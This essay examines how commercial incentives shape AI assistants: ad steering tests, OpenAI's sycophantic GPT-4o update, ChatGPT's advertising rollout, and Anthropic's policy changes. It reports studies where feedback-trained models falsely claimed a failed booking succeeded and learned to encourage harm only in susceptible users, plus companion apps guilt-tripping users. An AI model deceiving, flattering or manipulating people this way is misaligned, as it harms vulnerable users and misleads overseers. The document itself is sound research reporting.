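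They may also be a poor guide to what steering would look like if it did happen. Wu and colleagues used only written instructions, whereas a company could train a preference into the model, and asking the model to ignore its system prompt might then have no effect. But a company that cared about its reputation would probably not steer so strongly that its model recommended the more expensive flight 83% of the time.

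### How to detect steering in a live assistant

A single suspicious answer proves very little, because assistants often change their recommendations even without a sponsor. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Gemini 117 real shopping questions, three times each. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, only about 18% of all the products it named appeared in both answers. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products.

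They also compared the ChatGPT website with the API, the connection that software developers use. For the same question, the two shared only 12% of the websites they cited. Researchers find the API easier to test, but finding no bias there wouldn't prove that ordinary users get unbiased advice. The study didn't examine whether advertising influenced the answers.

The number of answers a test needs depends on the size of the bias. Suppose an assistant recommends a brand in a share p₁ of its answers when the brand isn't advertising, and p₂ when it is. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

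n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers in each group. If advertising raised the share from 20% to 40%, about 80 answers per group would be enough. If it raised the share only from 20% to 22%, they would need about 6,500, and more if they kept repeating the same few questions. Outsiders could therefore find crude steering cheaply, while a small bias spread over millions of purchases might escape them.

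They also need the right comparison. Famous brands advertise a lot and also get recommended a lot, so the two could be linked even if payments don't affect the recommendations. An advertiser willing to help could toss a coin each week to decide whether to buy ads. If the assistant recommended its products more often in the paid weeks, the payments would be the likely cause. Comparing unpaid weeks with each other would show how much the answers vary without payments.

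The data on live ads are much weaker. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* looked at 12,974 searches that produced an ad and found that the answer didn't cite the advertiser as a source in 96% of placements. This fits OpenAI's promise, but an assistant can recommend a company without citing its website. A stronger test would compare answers to the same questions with and without the company advertising.

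Counting recommendations alone would miss some kinds of steering. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should also measure how much an assistant writes about each product and how many caveats it adds. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study another method, in which the assistant asks questions that suit the sponsor. Suppose the sponsor's laptop has a long battery life but is heavy. The assistant asks how long the battery needs to last, never mentions weight, and then honestly recommends the best match for what the shopper has said. Researchers would miss this if they listed every requirement in the first message.

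A clear bias wouldn't prove that the AI company had sold its recommendations. Sellers can plant praise on websites that the assistant reads, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside tools that serve ads to the models that use them. To find out who was responsible, investigators would need internal records, such as the system prompt, the instructions for people who rate answers during training, and any targets that tied recommendations to advertising revenue.

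## What happens when models are tuned to keep people coming back

A company that trains or chooses its models by how much people like them or how often people return can end up with an assistant that works against its users, even if it never tells the assistant to favour a sponsor.

### How a business measure gets into a model

AI companies use reinforcement learning late in a model's training. The model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

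Suppose someone shows an assistant a poor business plan. The signal for accuracy gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of w and accuracy has the rest, the total scores are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w.

The frank answer scores higher when w is below 0.4. Above 0.4, training pushes the model towards flattery. An engineer who raised w from 0.3 to 0.5 might have thought they were listening to users.

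A business measure can also influence how a model behaves when a company chooses which version to launch. Companies often train several versions of an update and test them on small groups of users. If some versions flatter users more, and flattered users come back more often, a company that picks the version with the highest return rate will tend to pick a more flattering one, even if return visits played no part in the training.

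### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both routes seem to have contributed to an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI withdrew within days. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest outside account, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

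OpenAI's day-to-day goals changed within about two years, though its mission didn't. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalled that when the company hired a firm to measure its audience in early 2023, some colleagues asked why usage mattered. They were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

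For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, chose the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried them with some of ChatGPT's users. According to four employees, people preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The update's training included a new reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

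OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch to catch problems that the tests miss. Some said HH felt slightly off. A member of the team that sets ChatGPT's tone told the *Times* that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI gave HH's good numbers more weight than its testers' unease and launched the model.

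The update reached all users by Friday 25 April, and many immediately complained about ChatGPT's flattery. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It gave a more candid account on 2 May, when it said it had added a signal based on users' ratings and that several changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also admitted that launching the update despite its testers' doubts was "the wrong call".

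OpenAI says its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If they are right, the company had more warning than its own account suggests.

Restoring the earlier version, GG, didn't fully solve the problem. GG dated from late March, and Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding, so OpenAI made GG the default again. That decision is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the withdrawal of HH, because fewer people were complaining about GG.

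Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, are suing the company. The HH version can't explain most of these cases, since it was available for only a few days. Raine had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March.

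The cases also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Reporters looked for crises, and some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have been in crisis anyway. But OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and someone who came back every day to discuss a delusion would have counted towards its return rate the same way a satisfied customer did.

### What is known about the motive

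OpenAI has confirmed that it trained the update on users' ratings, that people in the trial liked it, and that it released the update despite testers' doubts. Employees told the *Times* that return visits counted in HH's favour, which is believable because OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in such trials. But neither OpenAI's accounts nor the *Times* investigation includes a message in which anyone asked for a more flattering model.

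Psychiatric Times (2025) states that OpenAI released the update "because it would boost daily return rates", and The Decoder attributes the company's approach largely to economic pressure. They may be right about the motive, but a manager who sincerely believed that people return to a better product would have made the same decision. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, takes that view, saying that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

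Judging a product by how much people use it is reasonable for a spreadsheet, but riskier for something people confide in. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but even then, heavy use is poor evidence that the product is helping.

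Evidence of a usage target is stronger for later in the year. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. He said the newer, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. This supports Hitzig's complaint that OpenAI optimises for daily users, though the *Times* doesn't report that the memo proposed using flattery to increase them.

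### Models that learned whom to manipulate

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the GPT-4o episode how much users' ratings contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied the effect of ratings separately in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. After each batch of conversations, they updated the model to make approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, then repeated the process.

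In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them. Despite its earlier safety training, the model was encouraging them within a few rounds.

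Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a harmful answer raises approval by 50 points among susceptible users and lowers it by 50 among the rest. Giving that answer to everyone would change average approval by

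0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 50 = −48 points,

while giving it only to susceptible users would add 0.02 × 50 = 1 point. Training for approval therefore rewards a model that can tell the two groups apart.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on those tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips.

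The researchers wrote simulated users who rewarded harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. It shows that a model trained on approval can learn to identify such people if they exist. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 2% would have been 10 million people. A company that looked only at average satisfaction could easily miss a group that size.

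### Competing for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win an audience from a competitor. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

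Training made the models more persuasive and usually less honest, even though they were instructed to be truthful. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. The trained model praised its soft silicone, which wasn't in the product description. El and Zou measured ten combinations of model and harm, and the harm got worse in nine of them.

The effect is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 14% rise, the share of misleading pitches went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per 1,024 pitches. The largest increase was on social media, where Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though its posts also became more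 popular.

The simulated customers never found out whether the watch case was really silicone, so a false claim couldn't hurt the seller's reputation. Real companies have reputations to protect as well as competitors to beat, and people who trust reputation as a check would expect them to be more honest. But an AI assistant's users often can't check its advice either, so the experiment is more relevant to them than to buyers of watch cases.

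### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and their makers profit from attachment more directly than makers of general assistants do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six such apps by having GPT-4o chat briefly with each one and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people read every reply and recorded whether it used emotional pressure, such as guilt, to keep the user from leaving.

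| App | Replies that used emotional pressure | Carried ads at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

These replies came after only four exchanges. It is less clear why they occur than how often. Models learn from fiction, where clingy characters are common, and users write many of the characters on Character.ai themselves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists training data, engagement targets and commercial incentives as possible causes of harmful traits, but doesn't test these hypotheses.

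De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people talking. They had 1,161 Americans talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. People also stayed longer when the chatbot's reply was possessive or tried to make them feel guilty, but these replies had a smaller effect.

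People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed for enjoyment. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many answered politely, including some whose chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm. The participants were paid and had only just started using the chatbot, so the figures may not apply to people who have used a companion chatbot for years.

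In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app. A neutral farewell scored 46, a plea not to abandon the chatbot scored 70, and the pretend grab scored 74. The promise of one more thing, which had held people longest, scored 43, no measurable increase over the neutral farewell. A company that cared only about its reputation would therefore stop using guilt but continue to make that promise.

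### Why people prefer flattering advice

People rate flattery highly partly because they mistake it for good advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which users asked whether they were in the wrong and the community said they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, which is probably more often than the community was mistaken.

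The researchers then had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it with a model that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, people who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imaginary conflicts. All three experiments measured only what people said immediately afterwards, not whether they went on to apologise.

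People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic model. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers suggest that people like to think of themselves as decent, and that a sycophantic answer lets them do so without changing anything. Its answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users had less to remind them of it.

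Neither a warm, human-sounding style nor being told that the advice came from a person reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right. A model that automatically agrees with people may therefore do as much harm in a cold tone as in a friendly one, and companies could probably drop the automatic agreement while keeping the friendly manner that users enjoy.

### Newer models and signs of restraint

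The 49% figure appeared in *Science* in March 2026 but describes models of GPT-4o's generation. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusions more often. That October, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two and found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems but still couldn't detect harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT team also found a significant improvement, except in how GPT-5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

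Those comparisons focused more on crises than on everyday flattery, and OpenAI has released newer models since. To learn whether the assistants of late 2026 flatter less, researchers could give them the same 2,000 Reddit posts, along with posts too recent to be in their training data. They would also need to test long conversations with memory on, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

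OpenAI has made some choices that seem to put users' welfare ahead of their approval. It made GPT-5 the default although many people found it colder, and it retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 despite a second round of #Keep4o protests. ChatGPT now suggests a break during long sessions, though Gizmodo notes that this had been recommended months before OpenAI adopted it. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) it announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact.

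Retiring GPT-4o may not have hurt OpenAI much. The company reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number could be several times higher, since ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month.

Break reminders may save OpenAI money, since a longer conversation costs more to serve but doesn't raise a subscriber's fee. They also don't conflict with a target for daily users, because someone who takes a break tonight can still come back tomorrow. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would let people choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT, at about the time Turley was asking staff for more daily users.

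### Size, competition or advertising

ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, so advertising can't have been necessary for what happened to GPT-4o. Companion apps don't need ads to profit from attachment either. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) argues that many of them sell continuity, because users must keep paying to keep the full relationship. Of the six apps in the table, the two that used the most emotional pressure carried ads, but so did Chai, which used less than Replika or Character.ai. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of ads from that of their other differences.

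Advertising could still make the problem worse, because each extra message is another chance to show an ad. If the ads earn more than the answers cost, the company loses its financial reason to let people stop chatting. OpenAI is now in that position with its free users, at least where it shows them ads.

A larger user base makes A/B tests more sensitive and gives a company more ratings to train on. As OpenAI grew, it also hired thousands of people, many of them from companies that aim to keep users looking at a screen. But much smaller companion apps use cruder tactics to keep people coming back. ChatGPT also became more flattering while it was growing fast and most of its users could easily leave. That doesn't fit well with the view that growth leads companies to treat users worse, which predicts the change will come once growth slows and people are locked in.

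Competition for users explains that timing better. A company trying to win people over gives them what they seem to like, and many people like agreement. Turley cited competitive pressure when he asked for more daily users. But competition also gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw HH within days, once users noticed the flattery and complained. Competition therefore seems to protect people from flattery they find ridiculous while exposing them to the kind they mistake for good advice.

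It also mattered who had the power to overrule the user trials. Some of the OpenAI testers responsible for noticing when a model felt wrong did notice, but the company gave more weight to the good results with users. Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials look good. If that rule had been in force in April, the testers' unease might have been enough to stop HH.

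## Whether AI companies have kept their promises as they grew

Dated promises are the easiest to judge because we can compare them with what the company did next. OpenAI's advertising has the fullest record. The company published its advertising principles before it sold any ads in ChatGPT, and it has since built the ad business quickly.

A company breaks a promise only if it does something it had ruled out. Users may dislike a change the company announced in advance, but that is a different complaint. A company can also narrow a promise by keeping to its wording while giving people less than most would have expected.

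### From "a last resort" to a billion dollars a year

In 2024, Altman called advertising "a last resort" and the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). People who quote him often leave out that, according to Fast Company, he said he would pursue ads if they were the only way to give the whole world access to good AI.

The remark therefore never ruled out ads. But OpenAI hasn't shown that the alternatives would have failed, and its subscriptions and business contracts were both growing when it turned to advertising. Altman probably needed the money more than before and also minded ads less.

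Competition delayed the ads for a while. On 2 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to concentrate staff on improving ChatGPT, and this paused all work on advertising, according to PPC Land. OpenAI announced its plans and principles six weeks later. It began testing on 9 February 2026, charging $60 per thousand views and requiring advertisers to commit at least $200,000. The business then grew quickly:

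| Date in 2026 | Countries | Advertisers | Annual rate of revenue | What advertisers could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 1 | A small group | None yet | Views of ads below answers |
| 26 March | 1 | Over 600 | $100 million | The same |
| 5 May | 4 | Not published | Not published | Clicks, through a self-service site |
| 31 August | Over 40 | Tens of thousands | $1 billion | Ads optimised for purchases and aimed at chosen audiences |
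| 21 October | 89 | Over 100,000 to date | Not published | Visual ads while ChatGPT makes an image, in a test |

The March count of advertisers comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*, and the August figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The October count in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* covers everyone who has ever run a campaign, so it doesn't show how many still advertise. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a count of 20,000 advertisers in late August.

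Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Ads had probably brought in less than $300 million by the end of August, so meeting the 2026 goal would have required about $2.2 billion in the last four months of the year, or an annual rate above $6 billion. The 2030 goal is about $83 a year for each of ChatGPT's present 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 83 cents at the August rate. OpenAI may gain users and charge more for each ad, but it seems unlikely to earn a hundred times as much without also raising the ad load.

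When OpenAI began the test, it said it would add formats, objectives and buying models over time, so expanding to new countries and opening a self-service site broke no promise. The growth in the table matters mostly because it tests Hitzig's prediction that later ads would strain OpenAI's rules.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

ChatGPT's ad system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system then searches its stock of ads for close matches, while a language model trained for the task suggests candidates based on the conversation. Other software removes ads that break a policy, have used up their budget or seem irrelevant. An auction then determines which ad appears and what it costs. A separate model writes a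 neutral introduction for the ad, and the ad appears below ChatGPT's answer.

Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe the subjects their product suits, and set the most they will pay, but they can't buy a place in a particular conversation. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, recommends starting at $3 to $5 a click and says OpenAI uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction".

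OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but the textbook version multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click. Suppose someone asks for dinner party recipes. A meal-kit company bids $5 a click, and the system expects 1% of people to click on its ad. A grocer bids $3 and the system expects 2%. Their scores are

meal kit: $5 × 0.01 = 5 cents

grocer: $3 × 0.02 = 6 cents.

The grocer wins despite bidding less. It pays only what it needs to match the runner-up's score, which is 5 cents ÷ 0.02 = $2.50 a click. If the meal-kit company had bid $7 instead, it would have scored 7 cents and won with the less relevant ad.

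This auction differs from what OpenAI told users in February, when it said that if several advertisers were available, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. Relevance still counts in the auction, but a less relevant advertiser can win by bidding more. OpenAI had described the February rule as how the test worked and had said that buying models would change, so it did announce this expansion. But few users will have understood from "buying models" that a higher bid could beat a more relevant ad.

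ChatGPT's ads have also not always been relevant. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026), the ads attracted clicks at a reasonable rate, but the problems came after the click. Advertisers have their own reason to want this fixed, since they don't want to pay for visitors who buy nothing.

### Whether ads influence the answers

OpenAI's promise of answer independence matters most, and nobody outside the company can verify it. EconoTimes reports that the ad system uses different services, models and code from the system that writes the answers, and that a failure in the ad system doesn't delay a reply. This separation makes it unlikely that an auction result would affect an answer by accident. But OpenAI trains both systems, and even without connecting them, it could train the answering model to favour the kinds of product that sell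 well.

In March, OpenAI said it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads, but it didn't publish the figures. The figures would be good evidence that people tolerate labelled ads, but not that the answers were unbiased.

*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI is having two advertising measurement firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, help evaluate whether ads stay away from conversations that might embarrass a brand. OpenAI could also let a similar firm test whether buying ads changes how often ChatGPT recommends the advertiser. It may have arranged only the first check because advertisers asked for it. Advertisers can make such checks a condition of spending money, while free users can withhold only their attention.

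The promise also covers less of what happens inside ChatGPT than it once did. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which lets people who click on an ad chat with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI had said in January that people would soon be able to ask ads questions, so it did not hide the plan. The agent's answers also aren't ChatGPT's, strictly speaking. But the user is still chatting with an AI in the same app, and labels did little to reduce the persuasive chatbot's influence in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment.

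A user who clicks on a mattress ad presumably expects a sales pitch, but it would be a problem if people lost track of which agent they were talking to. OpenAI said in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually describes ads that resemble the material around them, which seems to conflict with a promise to keep ads separate.

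### What advertisers learn and what OpenAI learns

OpenAI promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell user data to them. No public evidence contradicts either promise. Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw or clicked on an ad.

Advertisers can still learn a little about a ChatGPT conversation when someone clicks their ad, because they may add tracking tags to their links. A furniture shop could write one ad for people furnishing a nursery and another for students moving into a first flat, and tag each link differently. It would then know roughly what each visitor had been discussing, though it would sometimes be wrong because the context hints are loose. Search ads reveal much the same thing, but people tell ChatGPT more than they type into a search box.

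Much more information now goes from advertisers to OpenAI. By May, advertisers could use a pixel, a small piece of code on a website that reports what visitors do there, or send the same information from their own servers. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) explains that this lets advertisers see whether an ad led to a purchase or sign-up. OpenAI also learns what people bought elsewhere. PPC Land notes that the company's privacy policy doesn't describe the signals it uses to personalise ads beyond the current topic, past chats, memory and earlier responses to ads.

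Advertisers also gained a way to upload their own customer lists. OpenAI published terms for uploading such data in June, according to Digital Applied's *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and in August OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) listed "custom audiences" among the features it had introduced. When the test began, the company had promised guardrails against narrow targeting. A list of twelve past customers would allow narrow targeting in a way that a list of 50,000 would not, so OpenAI could show that it had kept this promise by publishing the minimum list size it accepts.

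OpenAI has therefore kept its privacy principle as written, but the principle now covers less of what users might worry about. OpenAI promised to stop data going to advertisers but didn't promise to limit what it collected from them. Advertisers pushed for the change. OpenAI says better measurement was one of the most requested features of the pilot.

Those measurements also shifted the ads team's goal from getting ads seen towards getting products bought. OpenAI first charged advertisers for views and then for clicks. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or aimed for a result such as a purchase. This goal is sensible and may reduce the number of pointless ads. Pursuing it also gives OpenAI a detailed record of which conversations end in a sale, which would be very useful if the company ever decided to weaken answer independence.

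### What users can still refuse

OpenAI's clearest promise is that people will always have a way to avoid ads. It has kept that promise so far, since its more expensive plans still have no ads.

Turning off personalisation doesn't fully stop OpenAI from tailoring ads to users. The company says it then stops using other chats and past responses to ads, but still chooses ads based on the current conversation. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* adds that people who refuse personalisation may still get ads based on their general location and type of device. However, OpenAI launched in the European Economic Area and Switzerland without any personalised ads. Europe's strict privacy law is the most likely reason, since the company introduced personalised ads elsewhere without waiting.

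OpenAI was less careful about consent when advertising its own products. On 30 April, it told American users that it would use cookies to promote its products on other websites, and WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* found the marketing setting already switched on. The information OpenAI shares can include whether someone has signed up for the free plan. OpenAI acknowledges that this counts as targeted advertising under some state privacy laws and lets people opt out. The company says it doesn't share conversations, so the practice doesn't break January's promise about advertisers. But users have to find the setting and switch it off, which gives them less control than the word "choice" implied.

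### Wider access and long-term value

OpenAI also said that it would pursue advertising only to support its mission and make AI more accessible. Advertising revenue is already significant. At a rate of $1 billion a year, it equals about 4% of the $24 billion annual rate of total revenue that OpenAI reported in March, and about a ninth of the company's estimated computing bill for 2025. Advertising may well be paying for better free answers, but outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI could spend the money on anything. They could partly check by tracking how many messages free users may send and which model answers them, and whether either improves as advertising grows.

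The promise to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue is even harder to check, but the visual ads OpenAI announced in October 2026 create a new incentive to break it. In *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, Schoon (2026) describes them as filling the processing time between prompts. A person who waits twenty seconds for an image sees more of an ad than one who waits two, so OpenAI now has something to gain from longer waits, which it did not before. It still has strong reasons to make images quickly, and there is no sign that it has slowed them down.

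The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports another step towards showing more ads. Three people told the publication that Magnite and PubMatic, which make advertising software, would bring in buyers for space that OpenAI hadn't sold. A company that cared only about users' experience might have left the space empty. OpenAI's system still decides which ads appear, so the ads won't necessarily get worse, but more answers will carry one. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports a test in which several advertisers share one placement, which would also increase how many ads each person sees.

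Williamson interviewed OpenAI's two heads of monetisation, Asad Awan and Benji Shomair, for *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*. Both had worked at Meta, so they know how a company's goals can drift as it grows. They may have learned from Meta's mistakes or brought its habits with them.

### Limits that applied only during the test

In January, OpenAI limited its test of ads in ChatGPT to adults who had logged in. By early May, advertisers in the United States could also reach logged-out users, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. The Keyword reported that these users were seeing ads while OpenAI's help page said they wouldn't "during the initial phase of testing". That phase may have ended without anyone updating the page. If not, this is the closest OpenAI has come to plainly breaking a promise about ads in ChatGPT.

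The change matters for children because OpenAI's promise not to show ads to people under 18 covered only accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to them. A fourteen-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in has no account, so the company has much less information for estimating their age. OpenAI says ads for logged-out users should suit all ages. The wording of the original promise hasn't changed, but some of the children it seemed to protect now probably see ads.

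OpenAI said that during the test it wouldn't allow ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. In October, it pointed to good results for WeightWatchers and for Dose, a wellness brand. These results don't show that ads appeared beside medical questions, since WeightWatchers could advertise next to a recipe. But someone who asks for low-calorie dinners may be dieting on a doctor's advice or recovering from an eating disorder, and the software can't tell for certain which. OpenAI had said it would expand as its safeguards matured, but it hasn't published how often they fail.

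Growth and losses both contributed to these changes. Their effects are hard to separate because the free users who cost so much to serve are also the audience that advertisers pay to reach. A smaller company with the same loss per user would have had less advertising to sell. Competition probably both slowed and encouraged the move to advertising, since it delayed the ads in December but also made it risky to save money by giving free users a worse product.

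### Anthropic's use of conversations for training

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said it didn't train its models on users' data unless they gave explicit permission. In August 2025, it began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to let it train on new chats and coding sessions. If they agreed, Anthropic would keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had to accept or decline by early October to keep using Claude.

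Anthropic did ask, so it can argue that it kept its word. But the notice showed a large "Accept" button above a smaller switch that was already on, so anyone who clicked through without reading gave permission. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent to cookies. That ruling doesn't settle whether Anthropic's notice was legal, but it fits what most people would understand by "explicit". Anthropic narrowed this promise, which it could have avoided by leaving the switch off by default.

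Anthropic said the data would help it build more capable and safer models. Competition was a more likely cause of the change than Anthropic's size. OpenAI, which was larger, already trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, so Anthropic had been giving up an advantage by not doing the same. The change didn't apply to business customers, who supply most of Anthropic's revenue and whose contracts forbid such use. The third view would predict this exemption, although the change applied equally to consumers who paid $200 a month and those who paid nothing.

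Users who change their minds can turn training off, but this only affects future training. Anthropic can't easily remove what a finished model has already learned from their data.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company will handle dangerous abilities in its models. The original version committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. This was the company's best-known promise, and keeping it could have cost a great deal of money.

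In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment with a version that separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals. It said it would consider delaying development if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, but it no longer promised to stop while others went ahead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped training models.

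Anthropic withdrew the policy's central commitment rather than just narrowing it. It did so openly, and had always said the policy could change. In a 2024 version, it had already warned that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. People who had read that passage closely would have been less surprised than those who had only heard about the pledge.

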